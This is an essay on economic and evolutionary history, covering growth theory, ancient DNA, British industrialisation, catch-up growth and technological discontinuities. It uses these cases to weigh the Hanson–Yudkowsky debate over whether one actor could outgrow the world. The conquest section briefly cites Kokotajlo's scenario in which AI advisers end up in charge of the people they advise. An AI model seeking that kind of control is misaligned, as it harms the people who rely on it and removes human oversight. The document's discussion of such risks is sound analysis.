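The economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory tries to explain stagnation, takeoff and lasting growth together. It begins with Michael Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas, which for thousands of years barely raised incomes. But technological change gradually sped up, which made education more useful, because educated people cope better with unfamiliar methods. Parents eventually chose to have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Better-educated people then improved technology even faster.

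Slow change can produce a sudden break without any special invention at that moment. Suppose, as an invented example, that technology improves by 0.01% a year for every million people who share ideas, and that parents start to pay for schooling only once that rate reaches 0.5%. As the population grows from 10 to 49 million, progress gradually gets faster, but nobody changes how they raise their children. At 50 million, parents start paying for schooling, which speeds up technology and makes still more schooling worthwhile.

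Smaller families also keep population growth from using up the gains, which is what ended the Dutch and Song bursts. But this came late in Britain, where births per woman did not begin a lasting fall until the 1870s. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that average schooling rose little, if at all, during the industrial revolution, and literacy did not predict which counties industrialised. Apprenticeship may have played the role that Galor gives to schools, at least at first.

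China had far more people than Britain, so population alone cannot explain why Britain crossed the threshold first. Galor attributes these differences in timing to geography, culture, institutions and the diversity of populations. His theory therefore mainly explains why growth took off at all and lasted, and it relies on the other accounts to explain where it began.

### One trigger or several conditions?

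Each of these explanations requires more than one condition. Allen's requires a large market and people able to build the machines, as well as high wages. Pomeranz's requires both coal and American land. In Kelly and colleagues' model, skilled artisans improve technology faster, and the higher output pays for better training, which speeds up improvement further until the economy moves suddenly to a much higher level. But science limits how far artisans can improve technology. If that limit is too low, no amount of skill leads to an industrial revolution, which is how Kelly and colleagues explain why India and China did not have one.

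When several conditions must hold at once, the last to arrive looks like the trigger, even though it would have done little alone. There was only one first industrial revolution, so nobody can test which conditions were necessary by removing them one at a time. Crafts argued in 1977 that luck may have played a large part in England industrializing first, and that France might have done so instead.

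The explanations differ over what Britain had, but most of them point to things that no inventor or firm could own.

| Explanation | What it explains best | Could one inventor or firm have held the gains? |
|---|---|---|
| High wages and cheap coal | Where machines first paid | No, because British rivals faced the same prices |
| Mechanical skills | Where the textile industry grew | Only while skilled workers stayed with one employer |
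| Science and craft | Why invention continued | No, because progress depended on many people sharing what they knew |
| Coal and colonies | Why land did not run short | Only by controlling most mines and plantations |
| Political institutions | Why threatened groups did not block change | Only while a patent or other legal monopoly lasted |
| Galor's threshold | Why stagnation ended | No, because it depended on the choices of millions of families |

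Boulton and Watt, the partnership that made James Watt's engines, came closest to an exclusive advantage. It had a patent until 1800, unusually good workmen and the best suppliers of parts, and foreign firms could not match its engines for decades. But it kept losing millwrights to competitors who offered higher wages, and those workers took their knowledge with them. When Matthew Boulton asked the engineer John Rennie to lend him a man in 1791, Rennie had none to spare and blamed "some Danish and American pimps" who had been recruiting around London.

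Patents gave inventors only limited protection. A court cancelled Arkwright's main patent in 1785, and Samuel Crompton never patented his spinning mule. Crouch (2025), in *2025 Economics Nobel*, reads Mokyr's history as evidence that the spread of knowledge did more for innovation than patents did. In Aghion and Howitt's theory, even a valid patent would not have fully protected an inventor, because it stops rivals from copying a product but not from learning from it and making a better one. The first inventor then loses the profits, but society still benefits from the knowledge.

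Hanson would expect this pattern, in which growth sped up across many firms because each could use what the others had learned. The pattern doesn't rule out a lone winner in every case. A firm could have pulled far ahead by supplying the last missing condition and keeping it secret while benefiting from the others. British inventors failed to do this because their most valuable knowledge was in machines that others could study and workers whom others could hire. Copying was harder for foreigners, who also had to find or train mechanics to build and repair the machines.

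## Did the first movers of past takeoffs leave everyone else behind?

British inventors could not keep their methods secret from one another for long, but Britain might still have kept them from the rest of the world. Hanson claims that in each of the three great accelerations, large parts of the existing world "exploded together". Critics reply that each began in a small population that then displaced others: a few thousand early humans in East Africa, perhaps 100,000 to a million farmers in the Middle East, and several million people in Britain.

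Both descriptions could be true. A new way of life can start in one valley and reach most of the world, either because neighbours learn it or because the founders' descendants come to outnumber the neighbours. Hanson's claim fits spread by learning much better than spread by population growth.

### Humans and the other apes

The arrival of humans is the hardest of the three accelerations to describe as shared. About 8 billion people are alive today, but only a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, and for chimpanzees human progress has mostly meant losing their forests.

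In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and are arguing about the first humans. The believer predicts that brains and language will produce complex machines within centuries, where evolution needed hundreds of thousands of years. The sceptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this. The sceptic adds that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA, so if humans can trade ideas, chimpanzees should be 95% as good at it and the two species will advance together. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth.

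Hanson accepted that chimpanzees were shut out of humans' gains. In a comment under the post, he wrote that useful genetic changes can almost never cross between species, so a better brain could spread only as its owners reproduced. But people can copy one another's ideas, which has limited how far any human group could pull ahead. Yudkowsky answered that people would be shut out of an AI's improvements just as chimpanzees were shut out of ours, but Hanson asked why other AI systems would not soon get the same improvements.

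Other kinds of human are a closer comparison than chimpanzees. Neanderthals made stone tools, used fire and had brains about as large as ours. Modern humans spread out of Africa around 60,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals had disappeared. People outside Africa get only about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. The two groups could interbreed and presumably could imitate each other, yet modern humans, who had started out as a small population, replaced the Neanderthals almost completely. Hanson's human era begins two million years ago, long before either group existed, so his account treats this takeover as an event within the era.

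### A better brain or better learning?

If one change in the brain started the human takeoff, a single inventor or machine might make a similar change. But if the gains came from knowledge that whole populations built up, a slightly better brain would help a lone actor much less.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested whether the human brain is unusual by counting its cells. She describes her method in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Researchers break down brain tissue until the cell nuclei float free in a liquid, then count the nuclei in samples. In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large. In primates, it is only ten or eleven times as large, so a primate brain has far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size would. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.

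Humans have the most neurons of any primate in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles much of our planning and reasoning. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives Herculano-Houzel's counts as 16 billion for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. The prefrontal region, at the front of the cortex, contains the same share of the cortex's neurons in humans as in other primates.

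The total number of neurons is a poor guide to ability. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

The neuron counts make it less likely that humans have a fundamentally new kind of brain. They don't rule out a threshold beyond which new abilities appear, because nobody knows how steeply ability rises with the number of cortical neurons. Having two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee might make an animal slightly better at many things, or it might let the animal do something chimpanzees cannot do at all, such as master a full language. The counts also provide little information about how the neurons are connected.

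*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls from humans and their extinct relatives, repeating the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates and family relationships. It found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones, with no sign of a leap in size when a new species appeared. Brains grew fastest among the Neanderthals, who still went extinct.

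Other researchers see a less even rise. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds a sharp upturn when the human genus, *Homo*, appeared about 2.5 million years ago, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes long periods without growth. Even so, the overall change was slow. Average brain volume took some seven million years to double roughly twice, from about 350 millilitres to 1,499, and has since shrunk a little. Farming and industry came after brains had stopped growing, so something other than bigger brains must explain the faster growth they brought.

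Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that people are clever mainly because they inherit tools, techniques and ways of thinking that no individual could invent alone. Simulations of their theory suggest how brains and culture could have grown together. Once a group shares useful knowledge, natural selection favours children who can learn more of it, and their larger brains then let the group accumulate more knowledge.

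On this view, innovation depends on how many people there are, as in Kremer's model, but also on how well they are connected. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which counties with more people produced more inventions per person. The effect was stronger where residents came from more varied backgrounds. This is good evidence about modern inventors, but we can learn little from it about how the process began two million years ago.

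A small change in the brain could also have had a large effect through culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an online essay on human evolution and AI, cites research on how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong, which is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A slightly better memory or a longer childhood might therefore have allowed knowledge to accumulate for the first time. Yudkowsky would then be right that a modest biological change made progress far easier, and Hanson would be right that the progress took a whole population, since a single human with the improved brain, born among apes, would have had nobody to learn from.

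### Was evolution looking for the easier route?

Christiano gives a different reason not to expect another jump like the human one. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and having offspring, not for producing technology or culture. Being slightly better at passing on knowledge did little for the individual, so a simple improvement could have gone unused for millions of years. People who build AI are trying to make it useful, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early, while the gains are still small.

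*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions this argument. It gives only a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Culture may be of little use until an animal is already good at reasoning and at living in groups. If so, there was no simple improvement for evolution to miss, and the benefits of culture did arrive suddenly. The essay also gives only a 30% chance that AI developers will pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of modern AI, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticizing them.

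The objection is reasonable, but researchers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, so one of them can have an idea alone only if all of their competitors overlook it. The case of neural networks shows that a field can neglect an idea in this way. That neglect helps a lone winner less than it first appears to, because the idea was in print and anyone could return to it.

### Farmers and foragers

Hanson wrote in his debate with Yudkowsky that the groups that adopted each new way of life "won so big that others were eventually converted or displaced". Researchers can now estimate how many people were converted and how many were displaced when farming reached Europe by using DNA from old bones to trace the later farmers' ancestry.

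Europe's early farmers descended mostly from migrants. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, farmers began to move into Europe from the Aegean and western Anatolia, in modern Turkey, about 8,600 years ago. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* estimates that Europe's early farming populations got about 80% of their ancestry from these incoming farmers and 20% from hunter-gatherers.

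In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) estimated how often foragers learned farming from farmers as it spread across Europe. They simulated individuals who moved around a map of Europe, had children, competed for food and sometimes taught farming to the foragers they met. They compared the results with the DNA of 618 early Europeans and with the speed at which farming had spread, about a kilometre a year. The simulation fit best when fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year and the two groups rarely intermarried.

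The speed of farming's advance could not show whether a few foragers joined the farmers or none did, because the pace in the simulations was about the same either way. Converts affect ancestry far more, since farmers are scarce at the edge of an advance and a forager who joins them there may have many descendants in the land they settle next. In a simpler version of the model, farmer ancestry fell below half once about one forager joined for every ten farmers at the edge in each generation.

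Farmers could have displaced foragers without killing them. In that simpler model, land supports twenty times as many people under farming as under foraging. Suppose a valley holds 100 foragers, and farmers move in and grow to 2,000. The foragers would be less than 5% of the valley's people even if none of them died or left. The foragers' way of life still disappeared, and DNA evidence cannot establish how much force that involved. *The genomic footprints of migration*, a review of ancient DNA research, describes a mixture of expansion, interbreeding and coexistence. Hunter-gatherer ancestry later rose as farming communities absorbed the foragers who remained nearby.

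Farther east, people did learn farming from one another or invent it separately. LaPolice and colleagues note that farming arose among genetically distinct groups in several parts of the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf. Hunter-gatherers in Anatolia then took up farming themselves, and their descendants carried it into Europe.

Other peoples began farming without help from the Middle East. Farmers domesticated rice and millet in China, maize in Mexico, and potatoes in the Andes. Farming also arose independently in New Guinea and eastern North America, and probably in sub-Saharan Africa. Middle Eastern farming spread at a kilometre a year and took about 3,000 years to cross Europe, so people on other continents had plenty of time to develop their own. The early farmers overwhelmed their neighbours in Europe, but no group of them came close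 to taking over the world.

### Britain's lead

Great Britain had about 8 million people in the 1760s, roughly 1% of the world's population. By Angus Maddison's estimates, the United Kingdom's share of world output rose from 2.9% in 1700 to a peak of about 9% around 1870. The United Kingdom was never the world's largest economy. China was still larger in 1870, and the United States passed both within about twenty years.

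Britain's output would have needed about five doublings relative to the rest of the world's after 1700 to match everyone else's combined. It achieved fewer than two in 170 years. Britain came closer in manufacturing, according to rough estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1830 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 9.5% | 22.9% | 13.6% |
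| United States | 0.1% | 2.4% | 14.7% | 32.0% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| China | 32.8% | 29.8% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| India | 24.5% | 17.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

By these figures, Britain overtook China as the largest manufacturer only around 1860 and lost first place to the United States before 1900. Its lead over the other large economies in income per person lasted longer, from about the 1820s until around 1900.

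Parliament had tried to protect that lead by law. From 1718 it punished people who recruited skilled workers to go abroad, and from the 1770s it banned the export of textile machinery. Neither law worked well. Richard Arkwright patented his water frame in 1769, and by 1784 the merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was running a copy of Arkwright's system near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and had rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was making wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843, when Britain still led the world.

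Other countries could copy British mills much faster than they could catch up with Britain. Germany had a modern cotton mill fifteen years after Arkwright's patent, but Germany took more than a century to overtake British manufacturing. Egypt had about 30 cotton mills and 30,000 mill workers by the early 1830s, but its industry declined after its ruler, Muhammad Ali, died in 1849.

Some countries also declined in absolute terms. Bairoch estimated that India produced less manufacturing per person in 1900 than in 1750, as Indian spinners and weavers lost their markets to British factory cloth. Historians disagree about how much of the decline was due to cheaper machine-made goods and how much to colonial rule, which kept India from protecting its industry with tariffs.

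Hanson's description therefore fits part of the world. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced about a quarter of world output in 1820 and more than half in 1913. Their growth sped up together and, as a group, they outgrew everyone else. But the group consisted of about twenty competing countries, and the one that started first had a shrinking share of the total by 1913.

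### Gaining power by conquest

A country can also gain power by taking what others have, as Britain did in India, though the usual examples come from the sixteenth century.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts in 2020, used three conquests to argue that a small force with only a modest advantage can sometimes take over a far larger region. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, fought his way out when the city rose against him, and returned to capture it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro set out against the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. An Inca army of about 40,000 was nearby, according to the Macmillan textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around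 the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. In several of Afonso's battles, the other side had more cannons. Kokotajlo also asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience with conquest. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

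Critics say the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Europeans took until the late nineteenth century to conquer most of Africa, where people had long lived with the same diseases. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled, that it struck Cortés's local allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. He argues that even if disease had made the empires 90% weaker, they would still have been far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. But an empire that has lost most of its people and commanders may be much more than 90% weaker, because few are left to organise a defence.

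Kokotajlo also denies that he picked three lucky winners, saying that few such expeditions failed. But some failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

Cortés's local allies matter most when comparing him with a lone winner. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from cities that hated Aztec rule. The Spaniards had turned a divided region against its rulers, and they later betrayed the allies who had done most of the fighting. Counting those allies, Cortés's force had doubled about every three months for two years. No economy has grown nearly that fast, and he did it without producing anything. Kokotajlo accordingly imagines an AI takeover in which people advised by AI fight other people, and the AI advisers end up in charge.

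These conquests weaken Hanson's case that a small project must outgrow the rest of the world before it can dominate it, but they don't show that such a project could speed up world growth. Mexico's population collapsed under Spanish rule, and Spain was not the first to industrialise despite its empire. The conquerors also relied on enemies who knew nothing of them or their methods, which is much less likely when rivals watch one another closely.

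### How far ahead the first groups got

| Takeoff | First group | Speed of spread | Who shared in the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans | Probably some thousands or tens of thousands of people in Africa | About 45,000 years from leaving Africa to settling the Americas | Their descendants; other human species left only traces of DNA, and other apes gained nothing |
| Farming | Perhaps 100,000 to a million people in the Middle East, with separate beginnings elsewhere | About a kilometre a year across Europe | Mostly farmers' descendants in Europe; peoples elsewhere who learned or invented it |
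| Industry | About 8 million people in Britain | 15 years to the first copied mill in Germany; about a century for the United States to overtake Britain in income per person | Western Europe and North America first, then Japan; India and China lost ground |

Early farmers had time to pull much further ahead than British manufacturers did. At Hanson's growth rate for the farming era, an economy would have doubled more than three times, growing roughly tenfold, in the 3,000 years farming took to cross Europe. British output grew by only about 20% in the fifteen years between Arkwright's patent and Brügelmann's mill. Industry spread more widely than farming had partly because copying had sped up much more than growth. If an economy doubled every year and outsiders still needed fifteen years to copy its methods, it would grow more than 30,000-fold before they succeeded.

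## Why have the fastest-growing countries been latecomers?

The countries that industrialised in the twentieth century grew much faster than Britain had, because they could adopt methods that the leading countries had to invent. This was an easier route in Hanson's sense, and economists call the result catch-up growth. It is the clearest case on record of some countries outpacing the rest by such a route.

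### Why later starters doubled faster

In *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, Parente and Prescott (2004) timed how long 56 countries took to double their income per person from about $2,000 to $4,000 in 1990 dollars, or from a tenth to a fifth of the 1985 American level. The median was 45 years for countries that reached $2,000 before 1950 and 15 years for those that reached it later. The comparison excludes countries that were still below $2,000 in 1965, so it covers only latecomers that had already made some progress.

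The table gives doubling times for individual countries. The British and American figures are for the rise from $2,000 to $4,000 and come from *Rich Country, Poor Country* (Peterson 2009), an article on Parente's research. The other rows start from whatever income the country had at the time. Peterson puts the rise from $2,000 to $4,000 at closer to 15 years for South Korea and China.

| Country | Doubling began | Years to double income per person | Growth per year |
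|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Early 1800s | About 55 | 1.3% |
| United States | 1860 | About 40 | 1.7% |
| Japan | 1885 | 34 | 2.1% |
| Japan | 1957 | About 8 | 9% |
| South Korea | 1966 | 11 | 6.5% |
| China | 1977 | 10 | 7.2% |

According to Parente and Prescott, Japan's income per person rose from 25% to 50% of the American level between 1957 and 1969. American income rose by 40% over the same period, so Japanese income grew 2.8-fold in twelve years. Japan had grown only about a quarter as fast in the 1880s, so a lasting national talent for growth cannot explain the later pace.

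In 1952 the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that the further behind a country is, the larger its backlog of methods to adopt. Adopting a method usually costs much less than inventing it, because the adopter doesn't pay for the failed designs. A country that bought its first steam engine in the early twentieth century got one that engineers elsewhere had spent two centuries improving.

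A second reason, from Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory, is that capital earns more where it is scarce. Suppose output per worker rises with the cube root of capital per worker, so eight times as much machinery only doubles output. A leading country has 8 units of capital per worker and produces 2 units of output, while a latecomer has 1 unit of capital and produces 1. Both invest 30% of their output, and nothing wears out. The next year, the latecomer's capital grows by 30% and its output by about 9%, while the leader's capital grows by 7.5% and its output by about 2.4%. But by the time the latecomer has 4 units of capital, half what the leader started with, its growth has fallen below 4% a year.

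Both mechanisms need a large gap between rich and poor countries, so growth miracles became possible only after the leaders had pulled far ahead. Parente and Prescott note that in 1700 the richest country was less than three times as rich as the poorest, so there was little to gain from copying. By 2009, according to Peterson, the ratio was 50 or 60 to one.

The theory fits Japan less well than this suggests. Parente and Prescott simulated a Japan that suddenly became as efficient as the United States in 1957. When they counted only buildings and machines as capital, the simulated country caught up faster than the real one. To match the real pace, they had to include training, research and similar spending, and to assume that countries invest 35–55% of national income this way without recording it as investment. They find some support for a figure that high in evidence on what firms and workers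 spend, but no one can confirm it from the national accounts.

### Most latecomers did not catch up

Being behind is not enough to make a country grow faster than richer ones. The World Bank compared growth in income per person in the United States with the average of 111 countries. From 1960 to 1979 the two were almost equal, at 2.7% a year in the United States and 2.8% on average. From 1980 to 1999 the United States grew faster, at 2.4% against 1.4%. After 2000 the average country grew faster, at 2.4% against 1.2% in the United States.

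The averages also hide large regional differences among countries that could all have bought the same machines. According to Econlib, average income in 16 Asian countries rose from 11% of the American level in 1960 to 26% in 2000. Over the same period, it fell from 27% to 17% in 22 Latin American countries and from 12% to 7% in 41 sub-Saharan African countries.

Parente and Prescott think that countries differ mainly in how much they stop people from using better methods, usually to protect those who profit from the old ones. Peterson gives an example from Peru in the 1980s, where the economist Hernando de Soto needed 256 working days to get the eleven permits for a new business, compared with half a day in New York.

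On this view, free trade between self-governing states weakens such protection because an industry in one state cannot keep out a more efficient rival in another. The six countries that founded what became the European Union raised their output per hour from 53% of the American level in 1957 to 102% in 1993. Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Sweden, which stayed outside, went from slightly more productive than the six to 19% less productive. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two small groups of countries. South Korea and Taiwan belonged to no such union, so Parente and Prescott point to other causes there, such as conditions attached to American support.

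Even a successful latecomer may take decades to start catching up. Japan opened its ports to Western trade in the 1850s, but Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025) find that it started to gain on Britain only after 1890, and on the United States only after the First World War.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's growth in income per person rose from 0.6% a year to 6.9% around 1962, and from 4.4% to 8.0% around 1984, according to *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004). From 1965 to 1990, growth averaged 7.1% a year, compared with 2.4% in high-income countries, according to World Bank figures in *Economic Growth in East Asia*. At those rates, South Korean income per person rose more than fivefold in 25 years, but only roughly tripled relative to that of the rich countries.

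Growth accounting suggests that most of this came from investment. In Kim and Lau's estimates, also in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, capital supplied 67% of South Korea's growth of 8.6% a year from 1960 to 1990, labour 19% and technical progress 14%. Technical progress therefore added about 1.2 percentage points a year, less than the 1.5 points in the United States over a similar period. But the method counts an imported machine as capital even when its value lies in the foreign technology inside it, so these figures probably understate how much South Korea gained by copying.

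CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* shows that South Korean income per person had passed $40,000 by 2020, roughly two-thirds of the American level. Growth has slowed, partly because the gap with the United States is smaller and partly because the workforce is ageing. The whole economy grew by about 2% in 2024 and 1% in 2025.

China began later and was much poorer. Its growth in income per person rose from 1.7% a year to 6.7% around 1978, when the government began to dismantle central planning, and reached 9.7% a year in the 2000s. At market exchange rates, China's share of world output rose from under 2% in 1990 to about 17% in 2024. Its output therefore doubled between three and four times relative to the rest of the world's in 34 years, while Britain's went through fewer than two such doublings in the 170 years after 1700.

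According to official figures, China's economy grew 5% in both 2024 and 2025, about half its pace in the 2000s. Yet its income per person, adjusted for prices, is still about a third of the American level. As in the example with machines, growth slows long before a country reaches the frontier.

### Can anyone predict a takeoff?

Hausmann and colleagues found 83 growth accelerations in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. They counted an episode only if growth in income per person rose by at least two percentage points and averaged at least 3.5% a year over eight years. Income also had to end up above its earlier peak, which excluded simple recoveries. A typical country had about a one-in-four chance of starting an acceleration in any decade, and the typical episode left output almost 40% higher than it would otherwise have been.

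Hausmann and colleagues then tested whether reforms, political changes or better export prices predicted these accelerations. Broad economic liberalisation preceded or accompanied only 14.5% of them, and only 18% of liberalisations led to one. Their statistical model gave an average probability of acceleration of 10% for the years around a real one, compared with 7% in general. Reform was a better predictor of which accelerations would last. Of the 69 episodes they could follow for longer, 37 kept up growth of at least 2% a year over the next decade, and 16 turned into decline.

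These findings depend heavily on the data and rules used. In one data set Haiti's income grew by 12.7% a year after 1990, and in another it shrank by 5%. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the analysis and found that the results were sensitive to changes in the sample or measures.

Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues object to using one threshold for every country in *A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations* (2024). On their data, the 2004 rules find two accelerations in Zimbabwe, both short rebounds from a slump, and none in India, although the original study listed one there in 1982. They set a separate threshold for each country, based on the average and variability of its growth, and require growth to stay above it for at least eight years. Their method finds 134 accelerations in 110 countries between 1951 and 2023, including one in India from 2003 to 2019.

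Growth in these periods averaged 5.9% a year for 13.4 years, enough to slightly more than double income per person. The rule excludes periods shorter than eight years, so the average burst of growth is shorter than 13.4 years. Gootjes and colleagues also find that a stable economy does more to prolong an acceleration than any single reform, so twenty years of further research have not produced a recipe for growth.

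Fast growth is also a poor guide to later growth. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2013) compared countries' growth rates from one decade to the next. A country that grew five points faster than average in one decade typically grew only one to two points faster in the next. Past growth explained 6% to 13% of the differences in growth between countries. They conclude that lasting features such as culture or good institutions mostly affect how rich a country becomes, since these could hardly cause growth that comes and goes.

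They applied this pattern to China, also allowing for its income level, and calculated that income per person would grow by 5.0% a year between 2013 and 2023 and by 3.3% a year over the next decade. Growth in the 2000s had been 9.7% a year, and many forecasts for 2013 to 2023 were about 7%. Official figures imply about 5.6% for that period, so a formula that used no special knowledge of China was more accurate than those forecasts. They also warned that the slowdown would probably be abrupt, but it has been gradual apart from the pandemic years.

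Most countries that slowed down were still far from the technological frontier. Brazil's growth slowed after the 1970s, when it still had many methods left to copy. Catch-up growth can last only until a country runs out of methods to adopt, but politics, debt or bad luck usually ends it earlier.

### Guyana's oil

Guyana has recently grown faster than South Korea or China ever did, mainly because of oil rather than copying. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015 and began producing it in late 2019. By official figures, the economy grew by more than 60% in 2022, about a third in 2023 and about 44% in 2024, so output roughly tripled in three years.

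Growth from oil depends on pumping more each year. Guyana's growth dropped to 7.5% in the first half of 2025, before the next production ship started up, but was about 19% for the whole year. The companies have found more than 11 billion barrels, enough for about thirty years at the late-2025 rate of around 900,000 barrels a day. Once production levels off, oil will keep bringing in money but stop adding to growth, so in the terms of the earlier example, Guyana is getting a very large jump in level.

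Rivals cannot copy an oil field, so Guyana's advantage is more exclusive than the advantage most inventions give. It is also narrow, because much of the non-oil economy's growth, which was about 13% in 2024, came from construction funded by oil money. Guyana still produces only about 0.02% of world output, and its economy would have to double about twelve more times relative to the rest of the world's to match it.

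Earlier windfalls followed a similar course. Hausmann and colleagues found that a large improvement in export prices made an acceleration more likely but did not help it last. Growth sped up in Ecuador, Algeria, and Trinidad and Tobago during the 1970s oil boom, but incomes in all three shrank in the decade after their fast growth ended.

### Has a leading country ever grown this fast?

A latecomer can grow quickly by adopting what the leaders already know, so its advantage shrinks as it catches up. Catching up could still give a very populous country a large share of world output. If China reached the American level of income per person while every other country kept its present position relative to the United States, China would produce a little over 40% of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries. That would take about four decades even if China's income per person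 grew three percentage points a year faster than America's, and Pritchett and Summers's results make such a long run of fast growth very unlikely. For China to reach that share, other latecomers would also have to stop catching up.

No country has sustained miracle growth rates at the frontier. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Parente and Prescott found that the leading country always took at least 80 years to quadruple its income, and that no country near the top had ever done so in 25 years.

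The nearest exception is the United States during the Second World War. Its total output almost doubled between 1939 and 1944, although it was already the world's leading economy and had no one to catch up with. But it began with millions of people out of work after the Depression, and it could use them and idle factories to make weapons. Output fell by more than a tenth in 1946, when the weapons orders stopped.

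The record covers only two leaders, Britain until about 1890 and the United States since then. Both had to invent most of their own improvements and relied on human researchers to do it, which limited how fast they could grow. A leader with a faster way to invent could grow faster than either did.

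## When has a single technology suddenly begun to improve much faster?

No country at the frontier has grown at miracle rates, but some technologies have, within a few years, begun to improve many times faster than before. An actor hoping to outgrow the world would probably need such a technology, and would need it to keep improving. The main collection of cases is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts, a small research group on the future of AI, kept extending until 2020.

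### Counting a jump in years

The researchers looked for discontinuities, which are single advances far ahead of the past trend, and measured each one in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. When the past trend is exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead. If a quantity used to double every 50 years, a sudden fourfold rise is two doublings, or 100 years of earlier progress.

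A jump can equal many years of earlier progress just because that progress was slow, and the number of years also depends on exactly what is measured. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time, because that height had dropped whenever a tall spire collapsed and had recently been rising again.

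How far ahead of its trend a technology appears also depends on the curve used for the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing almost hyperbolically, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Because the hyperbolic curve reached infinity in the late 1860s, even a much larger ship could hardly have been further ahead of it.

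The study covered 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were worth at least a century. Many of these jumps came from short or noisy records, where almost any new figure could look surprising, so the researchers called a jump "robust" only if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of a century or more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

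| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of the tallest structure | About 9,000 | Four taller pyramids in about a century, then almost nothing for nearly 4,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | The cable failed within weeks |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 | No larger ship for about 40 years |
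| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Lasting service and faster cables |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 | Nothing higher until a German rocket in 1942 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Faster and faster record flights until 1974 |
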